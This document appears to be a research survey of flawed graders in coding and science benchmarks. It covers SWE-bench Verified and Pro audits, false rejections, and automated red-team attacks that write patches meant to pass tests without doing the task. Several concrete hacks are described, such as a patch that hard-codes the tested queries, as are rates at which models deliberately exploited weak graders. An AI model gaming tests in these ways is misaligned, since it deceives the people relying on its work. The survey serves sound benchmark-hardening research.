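Even a small deduction can affect training. GRPO compares completions within a group, so if half of them score 1.00 and half score 0.99, their advantages are +1 and −1, just as if the scores had been 1 and 0. But if the completions also differ by several points for layout or wording, those differences will outweigh the deduction for the wrong number. Shi and colleagues recommend giving no reward unless the most important facts are correct, and giving partial credit only for the rest.

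*Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) also reports that many graders for work spanning several applications mainly checked whether the results were consistent with each other. Such a grader might accept a column of wrong figures because the total equals their sum. The remedy was to replace values computed during the run with fixed values from the reference solution.

Scale also tried a language-model judge, which gave a known-perfect financial memo only half marks because the software that prepared its input had extracted the text and tables but left out the charts. The score rose to 0.98 once the judge could see the charts. Even without them, the judge had given credit for the charts. It tended to accept material it could not read, whereas jsonschema rejected all such material.

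### Altered scientific results and an automated attacker

The Terminal-Bench team released a science edition of its benchmark of command-line tasks in August 2026. The edition's 70 tasks require results such as fitted models, reconstructed images and proofs, and each task has its own tests. Researchers submitted 920 proposals, and specialists reviewed both the science and the grading of each task before accepting it.

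*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) is mainly about tests of software patches, but it also examined these graders in two ways. In one, a program altered the reference solution's output files by scaling the values, adding noise, shuffling rows, cutting files short, or replacing values with a constant or with markers for missing numbers. Rajan ran each of the 780 altered outputs, which covered 40 tasks, through its task's real grader.

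Thirty-five of the graders rejected every output that was clearly wrong by the task's standard of precision. Four accepted outputs that were scaled or corrupted beyond that standard. Another checked only the number of rows and the lowest value in each table, so it gave full reward even when the positions of the best solutions were missing.

Rajan fixed four of the five graders so that they still accepted the reference but rejected all the altered outputs listed for them. The remaining grader accepted an image whose values were 34% too high. The task allows a type of method that tends to underestimate values, and only a specialist can decide how large an error is acceptable. Running more probes would not settle that limit, because it is partly a question about the specification.

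Rajan's other approach was an automated red team, an AI agent instructed to earn the reward without doing the task. It had one attempt of up to an hour per task. It could study the task and build its own imitation of the grader, but it could not read the tests or tamper with the grading. It succeeded on none of the 61 tasks it finished, which included four of the five tasks with loose graders. Its true success rate could still be a few per cent.

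The two methods find different faults because an altered output is made from the right answer, which the attacker does not have. To benefit from a grader that accepts a 34% error in scale, an attacker would first need an image that is right in every other respect, and producing one is most of the task. The attacker instead looks for ways to avoid that work, and failing to find any is little evidence of how accurate an honest attempt must be to pass.

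Conversely, tests that alter outputs cannot expose a program that produces the correct output without doing the task. In a separate test with at most two attempts per task, an attacker that could read the graders succeeded on 1 of 67 tasks. That task asked for a program to decode stored text, and the attacker's program recreated the expected text without decoding anything. The benchmark's maintainers have since fixed the problem.

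The faults also affect training differently. A shortcut can let a policy earn reward without learning anything about the task. An overly wide tolerance matters mostly once the policy is close to a solution, because the grader then gives accurate and inaccurate results the same reward, which removes the incentive for further improvement.

Tightening a tolerance can cause false rejections instead. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) reports 28 defects in the graders of a suite that tests whether coding agents can revive old software. Twenty-four were false rejections and only two were false acceptances. Some graders had accuracy thresholds that a program following the specification could not meet. Running the reference solution through the grader did not reveal this, because the reference was being compared with its own results. The remedy was to solve every case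 as the specification instructs and measure the remaining error, since a grader that allows less error than that will reject correct work.

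## Coding tests that reject correct solutions: SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro

In many coding tasks, the reference solution and the tests come from the same change to a real project. The reference solution is therefore certain to pass, so running it doesn't show whether the tests would accept other correct solutions.

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) introduced the format in *SWE-bench*. They collected about 90,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) from 12 popular Python projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. They selected those that the project had accepted and that both resolved a reported issue and changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests before and after applying the rest of each change, and kept a pull request as a task only if at least one test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks.

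An agent receives the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix. It never sees the tests, which fall into two groups:

- **Fail-to-pass tests** fail on the old code and pass once the original fix is in place. They check whether the patch resolves the issue.
- **Pass-to-pass tests** pass both before and after the original fix. They check that the patch has not broken anything else.

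A patch earns credit only if it passes every fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass test. A typical task has about 51 pass-to-pass tests, but 60% of tasks have only one fail-to-pass test, so whether a patch counts as fixing the problem often depends on a single test.

### Tests written for one change

Programmers write a pull request's tests to confirm that one particular change works, so the tests can depend on names, messages and return values that the issue doesn't mention. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user had reported that a function ignored its "copy" setting. The project decided to retire the setting, and the hidden test requires a warning with the exact wording that the developers chose in a discussion the agent cannot see. An agent fails if it makes the setting work, or if it retires the setting with a differently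 worded warning.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) separates two causes of such rejections. One is overly strict tests, which require a particular implementation of the requested behaviour. In a task from pylint, a Python code checker, the user wanted type hints to appear in diagrams. The tests import a helper function called `get_annotation`, which the issue doesn't mention, so a fix without a function of that name fails before the tests can check any diagrams.

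Underspecified prompts omit behaviour that the tests check. One pull request to the algebra library SymPy fixed three problems in the same function. The task describes only one of them, but the tests cover all three.

Both faults are mismatches between the prompt and the tests, and changing either one can fix them. For the pylint task, a benchmark's maintainers could add the function name to the prompt or rewrite the tests so that they no longer need it, and the choice affects what the task measures.

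### The 2024 screening

OpenAI worked with 93 software developers to screen 1,699 of the original tasks. Three developers rated each task from 0 to 3 on how unclear the issue was and how likely the tests were to reject valid solutions. OpenAI used the most severe of the three ratings and discarded any task with a 2 or 3. It flagged 61.1% of the tasks for unfair tests and 38.3% for unclear issues, and removed 68.3% in total for these or other problems. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 of the remaining tasks.

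The true share of tasks with unfair tests was probably lower than 61.1%, because a task was flagged if any one of three developers objected. If each developer had independently objected to 27% of tasks, 61% of tasks would have had at least one objection (1 − 0.73³). OpenAI acknowledged that the filter was likely to be overzealous.

The best score of OpenAI's GPT-4o rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on Verified. Average scores also rose among tasks of similar estimated difficulty, which suggests that the screening removed unfair tasks and not just hard ones. But some unfair tasks remained. Reviewers can easily miss an overly strict test, because to notice it they have to think of a valid fix that it would reject.

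### The February 2026 audit and its selection effect

By early 2026, progress on Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tasks, OpenAI examined the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every problem they reported.

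OpenAI found that at least 59.4% of these tasks were flawed. The tests were too strict in 35.5% of the tasks, the prompts were underspecified in 18.8%, and 5.1% had other problems.

These percentages describe tasks that a strong model often failed. A test that rejects valid solutions makes a task harder to pass, so a sample chosen by failure will contain an unusually large share of such tests. For the whole benchmark, the calculation is:

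flawed tasks found = 59.4% of 138 ≈ 82

share of the benchmark = 82 ÷ 500 ≈ 16%

This 16% is a minimum, because OpenAI did not review the other 362 tasks. If 5% of those were also flawed, the total would be about 100 tasks, or 20%.

Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, had already made a similar estimate for the research group Epoch AI. They examined 40 of the 85 tasks that none of five leading submissions could solve, and judged 14 invalid. They estimated an error rate of 6% for the benchmark by applying that rate to all 85 tasks, and 10% by also applying it to tasks that only one or two submissions had solved. OpenAI's minimum is higher than either figure, even though Brand and Denain tried to judge strictly. Part of the gap may come from different standards, because reviewers can reasonably disagree about which details a competent programmer should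 infer.

If the 82 flawed tasks were impossible, a perfect agent would score 83.6% on Verified, only 2.7 points above the best score at the time. Yet OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had considered almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, required a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue did not specify. The model's written reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from Django's release notes.

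A strict test can therefore reward a policy for recalling or guessing hidden details of the original fix. Suppose several of 16 completions resolve an issue, but only one uses the name the tests require. GRPO would strongly reinforce that completion and make the other 15 less likely, including the correct ones.

### SWE-Bench Pro and the withdrawn recommendation

In February, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark from Scale AI. In *SWE-Bench Pro*, Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) had tried to prevent false rejections. People wrote a list of requirements for each task, based partly on what the tests checked. Where a task needed new functions or classes, the prompt also gave the names the tests used.

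Without these additions, OpenAI's GPT-5 fell from 25.9% to 8.4%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 fell from 22.7% to 8.2%. Deng and colleagues attribute the drop to false rejections. But the additions also explain what to build, so removing them may have caused some of the drop by making the tasks harder. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that correct solutions can still fail the original tests.

OpenAI then audited the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro, on which the best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter first flagged 286 suspicious tasks, which OpenAI then reviewed in two ways. In one, AI agents that could run the task's code investigated each task, and a researcher made the final judgement. In the other, five software engineers examined each task.

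| Review | Tasks judged broken | Share of the 286 | Share of all 731 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents and a researcher | 200 | 70% | 27.4% |
| Engineers | 249 | 87% | 34.1% |

OpenAI estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro was broken and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates the withdrawal to 8 July 2026.

The audits found flaws in at least 16% of all tasks in Verified and about 30% of those in Pro. The published figures of 59.4% for Verified and 34.1% for Pro can make Pro look sounder, but they are not shares of the whole benchmark. The two audits used different methods, but Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, applied one method to both benchmarks and also found Pro to be worse, flagging overly strict tests in 23% of Verified and 35% of Pro.

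Some of the tasks that OpenAI judged broken have weak tests that let incomplete fixes pass, so they cause false acceptances rather than false rejections. The engineers judged this the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks (about 69), while the review by agents put the figure at 4.1%. Other tasks have misleading prompts. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes one in which the prompt specified a single space but the hidden test required two.

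The share of broken tasks also differs from the false-rejection rate, since a strict test may reject only some of the valid patches. The company Datacurve estimated the false-rejection and false-acceptance rates on 30 randomly chosen Pro tasks, with ten model set-ups each attempting every task three times. According to VentureBeat, the tests rejected 24% of the correct patches and accepted 8.5% of the wrong ones. Datacurve uses these figures to promote a rival benchmark, and a language model labelled the patches as correct or wrong. With only 30 tasks, a few very strict tests could also have a large effect on the results.

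### Loosening the tests and regrading the patches

OpenAI's reviewers mostly relied on their judgement of whether a valid fix would fail the tests. Aggarwal and Hu checked such judgements by running code. Two language models from different companies read each prompt and its tests, without the reference solution, and looked for a reasonable fix that the tests would reject. A task counted as overly strict only if both models found such a fix. On tasks with known labels, this method caught 89% of those that people had found too strict and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones.

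Thirty leading submissions to Verified solved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the rest. The gap remained above 50 percentage points among tasks with similar difficulty ratings, but it could still reflect some other property of hard tasks. So Aggarwal and Hu had a language model loosen test requirements that the prompts had not specified. They then regraded 2,186 patches that had failed only the fail-to-pass tests of flagged tasks.

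With the looser tests, 1,331 of the patches (61%) passed. One Django task asked for a form field to show its maximum length in the page's HTML. The original test required the program to store the limit as the number 255, so it rejected patches from some agents that stored it as the text "255", which produces the same page.

Loosening any test tends to let more patches through, including wrong ones. As a control, Aggarwal and Hu made the language model loosen tests on tasks that neither judge had flagged, and 29% of the failed patches then passed. Most of those patches came from five tasks. In four of the five, the patches that Aggarwal and Hu inspected fixed the reported case but missed a related one that the removed check had covered. The 61% is therefore an upper limit on the share of patches in that measurement that the original tests wrongly rejected.

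Language models can also miss overly strict tests. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026) describes a Django task in which human reviewers objected to a test of a warning's exact wording, while a language model judged the test adequate. The model reached the right verdict after being given guidance drawn from earlier cases. The paper then used a judge guided in this way to filter training tasks. A small model trained on successful attempts at the remaining tasks solved 66.2% of Verified, reportedly 21.7% better than the same model trained without the filter. The filter removed unclear tasks and weak tests as well as strict ones, so the gain does not isolate the effect of false rejections.

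### Repairs in SWE-Bench Pro V2

Scale AI and Reflection AI released a revised version of the public tasks in October 2026. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes two audits that together flagged 200 tasks. (OpenAI's 200 came from a separate review.) In the first audit, an AI agent compared each instruction with the tests and the reference solution, and a person reviewed its findings. In the second, four agent set-ups attempted every task, and a language model judged whether the agent or the task caused each failure. The second audit found 39 tasks that the first had missed, because some faults become visible only when a capable agent writes a reasonable solution and the tests reject it.

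Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours reviewing the flags, and a final pass over the whole benchmark led to edits on 340 more tasks. In all, the team repaired 391 tasks and discarded 89, leaving 642.

| Main defect | Usual effect | Repaired | Discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests require something the instruction omits | Correct patches fail | 119 | 22 |
| Instruction contradicts the tests | Correct patches fail | 10 | 5 |
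| Instruction gives away the solution or test details | Task is too easy | 18 | 4 |
| Tests miss part of the change or check incidental details | Incomplete patches pass | 1 | 33 |
| Fault in the grading software or environment | Correct patches fail | 228 | 19 |
| Other | Mixed | 15 | 6 |
| Total | | 391 | 89 |

The 480 affected tasks make up 66% of the benchmark, but many of the changes were maintenance. For 223 tasks, the only specific change was to grading files, such as a script that ran a whole project's tests when it needed only one package's. The first four rows, which concern the instructions and the tests themselves, cover 212 tasks, or 29% of the benchmark. That is close to OpenAI's estimate, although the two teams defined defects differently.

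Faults in the grading software can still cause correct solutions to be rejected. In the old version, 44 runs failed because an agent had edited a data file that the hidden tests also needed to change, and the software could not install the tests over the agent's edit.

The engineers required each instruction to state any behaviour that the reference solution adds and a hidden test checks, but not how the reference solution implements it. One task involved listing the applications installed on a Mac. When an application's name was unreadable, agents used the name of its folder, "Sample.app", as the instruction seemed to require, but the test expected "Sample". The engineers added to the instruction that the ".app" ending should be removed. All five systems in a later comparison then solved the task, which no earlier set-up had solved.

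The engineers discarded a task if one of its tests depended on how the reference solution happened to be written, because explaining the requirement would have given the solution away. They did not change tests to fit the instructions.

This kind of repair removes a false rejection by narrowing the task. "Sample.app" was a reasonable answer to the old instruction but is wrong under the new one, so the same test now correctly rejects it. Aggarwal and Hu instead widened what the tests accept. Clarifying the instruction avoids the risk of accepting wrong patches, but it leaves the agent fewer decisions to make, so the repaired task no longer trains a policy to make those decisions itself.

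### Blind re-implementation

To check a revised instruction, Dan and colleagues gave it to a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution. The engineer wrote a solution from the new text alone, and the team used the revision only if that solution passed the hidden tests.

The second engineer's patch serves as an alternative valid completion, so it tests strictness better than the reference solution does. If a test requires a particular function name, the reference solution already has it, but the second engineer must find the name in the instruction or the existing code, or guess it. If the patch fails, the instruction may still be incomplete, or the engineer may have made a mistake, so somebody has to examine the failure.

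A pass is weaker evidence, because it covers only one of many possible solutions. If the tests reject a share *r* of valid solutions, then:

chance that *n* independent valid solutions all pass = (1 − *r*)ⁿ

If tests reject 30% of valid solutions, one correct re-implementation would still pass 70% of the time, and three would all pass 34% of the time. To be 95% confident that the tests reject fewer than 10% of valid solutions, a team would need 29 independent passes and no failures.

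Engineers are not fully independent either, since people who work professionally in the same language tend to make similar choices. Aggarwal and Hu found the same pattern among agents. Their judges flagged four supposedly sound tasks because the tests required a detail that the prompt left open, such as the order of a list, yet nearly all the leading submissions had passed those tasks. Such strict tests do little harm while everyone follows the convention, but they penalise a policy that departs from it during training.

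Agent runs provide many more samples. Claude Opus 5 solved all but four of the 642 tasks in V2, so the tests can have wrongly rejected at most four of its patches. That is strong evidence about Opus 5's patches, but the model may have seen the public fixes in training and remembered the details the tests require. V2 blocks internet access during the attempt, but that doesn't prevent an agent from remembering a fix.

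### Discarding tasks with weak tests

The engineers treated weak tests differently from incomplete instructions. They discarded 33 of the 34 tasks whose main defect was insufficient tests and repaired the other by adding one check. One discarded task asked for a new cache, which stores data for quick reuse. Its tests covered only error handling, so a cache that never stored anything could pass.

Writing new tests would have saved some of these tasks, but a new test can introduce a strict requirement of its own. Discarding the task avoids that risk but shrinks the benchmark. It also removes only the tasks whose weak tests reviewers noticed, and V2 still accepts some wrong patches.

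*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) describes the alternative, applied to 1,087 training tasks. Its team collected patches that passed the existing tests, had language models identify the wrong ones, and turned the evidence against them into new tests. They kept a new test only if the reference solution and every patch not labelled wrong passed it. This produced 493 tests for 143 tasks.

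The safeguard uses the other agents' patches as alternative valid completions, so it checks for excessive strictness more thoroughly than the reference solution could alone. But it depends on correct labels, because a new test built from a valid patch that was labelled wrong will reject correct work. When two of the researchers examined 15 patches that the models had labelled wrong, one agreed with 10 of the labels and the other with 12.

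## Coding tests that accept wrong patches: an audit checked by execution

A wrong patch that passes a test suite proves that the suite is too weak. Rajan's audit, which also covered the science graders described earlier, uses a language model to write such patches for tasks in the SWE-bench format, where hidden tests decide whether a patch earns credit. The first version, from June 2026, treated the model's patches as wrong because the model had been instructed to write wrong ones, but some were correct. The November version checks each passing patch by running code, and its figures replace the earlier ones.

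The procedure has four steps:

1. **Attack.** A language model reads a task and writes patches meant to pass the tests without fixing the issue. It works in three rounds, and in the later rounds it sees the logs of its failed attempts.
2. **Test.** Each patch runs against the project's own tests in an isolated copy of the project.
3. **Compare the text.** A program compares each passing patch with the reference solution and removes any that make the same changes.
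4. **Compare the behaviour.** A language model writes inputs for the patched code, and a script runs both versions on them. The patch counts as a successful attack only if the two behave differently on some input.

A task is hackable if at least one patch survives all four steps. Rajan took 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and dropped one because its reference solution did not pass, which left 49.

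### Attacks that turned out to be the real fix

With Claude Sonnet 4 as the attacker, 25 patches passed the tests. They covered 14 of the 49 tasks, which the first version reported as 28.5%. But five of the 25 patches made the same changes as the reference solution, and two more behaved identically to it on every input tried. One of those two came from a Django task about binary data, where the patch and the reference converted the data with different Python functions that return the same bytes.

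Three of the 14 tasks had no other passing patch. That leaves 11 hackable tasks, or 22.4%.

Rajan found the same problem in R2E-Gym, a collection of coding tasks for training agents. The first version had flagged four of the 16 tasks that gave a usable result (25%). The audit had not kept the patches, so Rajan compared the attacker's descriptions of eight passing patches with the reference solutions. Five described the real fix, although the attacker had labelled several of these hard-coded shortcuts. Both patches for one flagged task were among the five, so at most three of the 16 tasks (19%) were hackable.

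An attacker may write the real fix because that is often the shortest way to pass the tests, or because it has memorized the fix. According to OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, every frontier model the company tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem text for some tasks. When Rajan ran a newer attacker, Claude Sonnet 5.5, without showing it any of the reference solution, 28 of its 91 passing patches were still copies of the reference.

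### Different from the reference, but not always wrong

A patch that behaves differently from the reference may still be a valid fix. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) studied patches that three coding agents had written as genuine attempts and that had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified. A language model wrote new tests to look for differences in behaviour between each patch and the reference, and found them for 29.6% of the patches. The researchers examined 77 of these differing patches by hand. They judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, and could not decide about the other 51 because the issue did not specify the behaviour in question.

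One undecided case came from the plotting library Matplotlib, where saving a figure to a file caused a crash. Both the agent's patch and the reference patch stopped the crash. The reference patch also gave access to the figure's drawing canvas after the figure was reloaded, while the agent's patch left the canvas empty. The issue did not mention the canvas.

*Position* (Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026) recommends that any benchmark with a single reference solution declare which of that solution's behaviours are required and which are incidental. SWE-bench tasks have no such list, so Rajan uses the issue as a substitute. A stricter count includes a patch only if it differs from the reference on an input stated in the issue. Rajan also reports how many tasks had a patch that a person read and judged to be a hack.

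| What counts as a wrong patch | Hackable tasks | Share of 49 |
|---|---|---|
| Any attack that passes the tests | 14 | 28.6% |
| It behaves differently from the reference on some input | 11 | 22.4% |
| A person who read it judged it a hack | 8 | 16.3% |
| It behaves differently on an input the issue states | 4 | 8.2% |

The count falls from 11 to 8 because three tasks had only borderline patches. In one of them, the issue was about incorrect behaviour with an empty list. The patch fixed this only for empty lists, while the reference fixed it for any empty collection.

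The strictest count leaves out some obvious hacks. One patch worked only for the database name in the test. No other name appeared in the issue, so the patch matched the reference on every input stated there. The count also relies on a language model to identify which inputs are stated in the issue, and the model can get this wrong. According to Rajan's notes, another patch breaks an example that the issue gives as working, yet the strictest count omits that task too.

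The best of the four estimates for this attacker is therefore probably 16.3%, though it depends on one person's reading. The sample is also small and comes from only two of the benchmark's 12 projects, Django and the astronomy library Astropy. Even for those two projects, sampling error alone gives the 22.4% figure a range of roughly 13% to 36%.

### A stronger attacker finds more

The hackable share depends on the attacker as well as the tests. Rajan repeated the attack on the same 49 tasks with Sonnet 5.5, again requiring that a patch behave differently from the reference on some input.

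| Attacker | Hackable share |
|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 22.4% |
| Sonnet 5.5, reference withheld | 32.0% |
| Sonnet 5.5, shown 30 lines of the reference | 57.8% |

Both figures for Sonnet 5.5 are averages over three runs. When it could see part of the reference, it hacked 28 tasks in the first run and 35 (71%) in at least one of the three. The average implies that it hacked only 21 in all three. Counting a task as hacked if any run hacked it therefore raises the rate considerably, even with the same model and information.

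The 57.8% figure is relevant to a team that has the reference solutions and wants to find weak tests before training. A policy in training does not see the reference, so the 32.0% figure is closer to its situation. But a policy could exceed 32.0%, because it may attempt each task many times and receives a reward whenever a wrong patch passes. Nobody read any of the 179 differing patches that Sonnet 5.5 wrote, so its rates should be compared with Sonnet 4's 22.4%, not the 16.3% based on human reading.

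Some newer models exploit weak graders more than their predecessors, and others do so less. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, examined runs that had passed tasks in the original SWE-Bench Pro and counted the tasks that an agent had passed by deliberately exploiting a weakness. The rate was 24% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, 73% for its later Claude Fable 5 and 11% for Fable 5.1. For OpenAI's models, it fell from 68% with GPT-5.6 Sol to zero with GPT-6 Astra.

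Many of these cases involved finding the reference solution in the project's history, which is a different fault from weak tests. The study measured how models behaved when asked to solve the task, whereas Rajan asked the attacker to cheat. A model that can write a wrong patch that passes may not do so unprompted, though further training on a weak grader could change that.

### Why higher pass rates do not validate the audit

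If weak tests let wrong patches through, models should pass hackable tasks more often than other tasks. The first version of the audit checked this against the results of 134 public submissions to SWE-bench Verified. Among tasks that human reviewers had rated equally difficult, the average submission's pass rate was 14.1 percentage points higher on the flagged tasks, and 123 of the 134 submissions had a higher pass rate on those tasks. Rajan originally presented this as validation of the audit.

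The evidence was weaker than it looked because all the submissions attempted the same 49 tasks. If the 14 flagged tasks happened to be easy for other reasons, nearly every submission would show the gap. The later version therefore flags tasks at random within each difficulty rating and measures how often this produces an equally large gap, which was 8% of the time. Removing the three tasks whose only "attacks" were the real fix cut the gap to 7.6 points, but correcting the flags should have widened it if weak tests were the main cause.

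Sonnet 5.5's flags from its first run produce a much larger gap of 28.6 points, which random flags reached in at most 1 of 2,000 draws. But to flag a task, an attacker must write a patch that passes, and this is easier on tasks that honest agents also find easy. Overly strict tests can also widen the gap, because the attacker and the honest agents are both likely to fail them, which leaves the task unflagged with a low pass rate.

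In that run, Sonnet 5.5 passed 32 tasks with at least one patch, right or wrong, and those included all 28 hackable tasks. Flagging all 32 gives a gap of 27.1 points, almost as large as the gap for the 28 hackable tasks alone. When Rajan also matched the random flags on whether the attacker could pass the task, the result for the hackable tasks was no longer clearly different from chance (p = 0.09).

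Combining the three runs gives somewhat stronger evidence. The 29 tasks that Sonnet 5.5 hacked at least twice have a gap of 30.9 points, and a similar comparison with random flags gives p = 0.014. Weak tests may therefore raise pass rates somewhat. But 35 of the 39 tasks that the attacker could pass in at least one run were hackable, leaving only four for comparison. Such a correlation cannot replace checking the patches.

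### Wrong fixes in training data

Training examples can contain wrong patches even if nobody attacked the tests. In *SWE-smith*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025) planted bugs in 128 Python projects and kept each bug that broke at least one existing test. A language model then wrote an issue describing each bug. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made 17,906 attempts at a selection of these tasks, and 36% of the attempts passed. The team chose 5,016 of the passing attempts, at most three per task, and trained a 32-billion-parameter model to imitate them.

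Here the tests filtered the training examples rather than serving as a reward during training. A false acceptance is still harmful because it gives the model a wrong patch to copy. Creating tasks by planting bugs allows such errors, since a bug may change several behaviours but break a test of only one, and a patch can then pass by restoring only that one.

Rajan compared the patches in these runs with the reference solutions and confirmed 324 wrong fixes, or 6.5% of the runs. A first pass found 60, and a second pass over the remaining runs found 264. In the second pass, a language model wrote new probes for each patch. If a probe showed a difference on an input stated in the issue, two models screened the case, and then a model reviewed it more strictly. The total is a lower bound, since probes can miss a difference. It also depends on the models' judgement, because no person labelled any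 of the cases.

The audit of *Open-SWE-Traces* shows that execution can reveal many more differences than there are patches judged wrong. *Open-SWE-Traces* is a collection of coding-agent runs from the chip company NVIDIA, used to train smaller models. Rajan sampled 400 Python runs from its October 2026 release, each on a different task and each of which had earned a reward. The probes gave a usable result for 384 of them.

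| Result | Runs | Share of 384 |
|---|---|---|
| Differs from the reference only on inputs outside the issue; not reviewed | 164 | 42.7% |
| Only one of the two screening models called it wrong; not reviewed further | 8 | 2.1% |
| Both screens and the stricter review judged it wrong | 9 | 2.3% |

Rajan reports that 2.3% of patches were wrong. Counting every difference found by execution as an error would have put that share above 45%. The 2.3% figure is probably too low, because some of the 164 unreviewed runs may also contain wrong fixes. It is also not directly comparable with the 6.5% for the SWE-smith runs, because the two audits searched the patches differently.

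In seven of the nine confirmed cases, the patch fixed the issue incompletely or broke something else. In the other two, the tests checked only unrelated work from the same pull request, so a patch could earn the reward without addressing the issue. Pull requests that combine several changes can therefore cause lenient errors as well as the strict ones described earlier.

Searching for wrong patches that pass the tests will not find every fault in a training task. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports that its developers merged 305 fixes across 114 repositories of training environments during a training run. They found that some R2E-Gym tasks had empty descriptions and that SWE-rebench V2, the source of the tasks in Rajan's *Open-SWE-Traces* sample, revealed the names of hidden tests in its feedback.

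### SWE-Bench Pro V2 after its repair

Rajan also attacked 100 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro V2, sampled across its projects. Sonnet 5.5 attempted each task twice, once with only the information an ordinary agent gets and once after reading the tests. An attack counted only if its patch failed a new test that the reference solution passed.

Twenty-three of the 100 tasks were hackable. One successful patch was supposed to rewrite search queries by a general rule but instead used a table of the 16 queries in the tests. Another added a security option that blocked only the two unsafe arguments used in the tests. For 35 more tasks, a patch passed the tests but the probes could not establish whether it was correct, so the hackable share for this attacker is between 23% and 58%.

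The repair by Dan and colleagues could remove only the weak tests that reviewers had noticed. An automated attacker finds others with little effort because it generates the wrong patches that a reviewer would have to imagine.

Some other recent benchmarks were harder to hack with the same kind of attack. Sonnet 5.5 hacked 9 of 112 tasks in DeepSWE 1.1, another coding benchmark, and 2 of 62 command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.1, the latter two only after reading the tests. A hackable task also may not have misled anyone yet. Among 1,344 passing patches from five leading models on DeepSWE 1.1, Rajan confirmed 12 as wrong.

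### Tests that fail on the reference solution

The obvious way to repair a weak test suite is to add a test that the known wrong patch fails. In Rajan's repair study, a language model wrote such tests for 11 tasks with low quality scores. The score combined how well the existing tests separated good patches from bad ones, how often attacks succeeded, how closely a model judge agreed with the tests, and how often public submissions solved the task. The study's first version reported that 9 of the 11 tasks rose above the threshold for keeping them. That result relied on a model judge's opinion of whether each new test would block the attack.

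In the main repair run, the system first ran each new test on the reference solution. Of the 105 tests that either passed or failed, 65 failed, a defect rate of 61.9%. Six more crashed or did not run. One faulty test expected a function to turn HTML codes into ordinary characters, but the function does the reverse. A grader that included this test would reject every correct solution.

A test that accepts the reference patch may also accept the attack patch. To measure how well the judge detected this, Rajan took 92 cases, from four repair runs, in which the judge had said a test would block the attack, and ran each test on both patches.

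| Result of running the test | Cases |
|---|---|
| Accepts the reference and rejects the attack | 31 |
| Rejects the reference | 14 |
| Accepts both patches | 16 |
| Could not be determined | 31 |

The judge was right in 31 of the 61 cases with a clear result, or 51%. All 14 tests that rejected the reference came from the run that did not check tests against it first. In the three runs with that check, the judge was right in 26 of 42 clear cases (62%), and every clear error was a test that accepted both patches.

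The judge assessed new tests using a method from *Agentic Code Reasoning* (2026), which reports 93% accuracy on a different problem, deciding whether two patches are equivalent. Rajan found that the judge correctly described what a test was meant to check but missed that the test would crash or that it relied on a false assumption about the program.

For three of the 11 tasks, the only "attack" had been the real fix. A test cannot accept the reference and reject a patch with the same changes, so these tasks had nothing to repair. The judge still approved blocking tests for at least two of them.

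That left eight hackable tasks. In the run without the reference check, the judge reported seven as repaired, but execution confirmed only one. In the main run, which included the check, the judge reported five and execution confirmed two. A fault in the audit's software also lowered the second result. A later run had overwritten the file of attacks, so 19 of the 20 attack texts that the new tests targeted differed from the patches that had passed. The fault produced no error message, and Rajan discovered it only by running the tests on the original patches.

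The November version requires running a new test to confirm every repair, and the test must pass on the reference and fail on the attack. Rajan obtained such tests for all 23 hackable tasks in the SWE-Bench Pro V2 sample, all nine wrong fixes in the *Open-SWE-Traces* sample and 290 of the 324 in the SWE-smith runs. A different wrong patch may still pass these tests.

The new tests could also reject valid patches, because the only correct solution they have to accept is the reference. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this risk in *SWEPatchTest* for tests that coding agents wrote for 619 tasks. They ran the tests on 27,749 patches that the benchmarks' official tests had labelled correct and 54,830 labelled wrong. The tests written by GPT-5.6 Sol rejected 88.6% of the wrong patches, the highest share of any agent, but accepted only 50.2% of the correct ones. Sol's tests failed on the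 original code and passed on the reference in 59.3% of tasks, but classified every patch correctly in only 9.2%.

The team had left out the easiest tasks, so these figures may overstate the problem for ordinary ones. Some of the official labels may also be wrong. In one task on the web server Caddy, a test written by GPT-5.6 Sol required an error when a particular setting was empty, which the issue did not require. The test rejected a patch that the official tests accepted. Because the reference patch passed, the false rejection showed up only when the test was run on other agents' patches.

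## Checking solutions that have already passed: TestJack

Rajan's attack audit measured how many tasks could reward a wrong patch, not how often agents submit one. An honest agent can also pass weak tests with a wrong patch, even on a task that no attacker managed to hack. To measure how much wrong work a grader accepts, a tester has to collect the accepted solutions and check them. In training, the share of these solutions that are wrong is the share of rewards going to wrong work.

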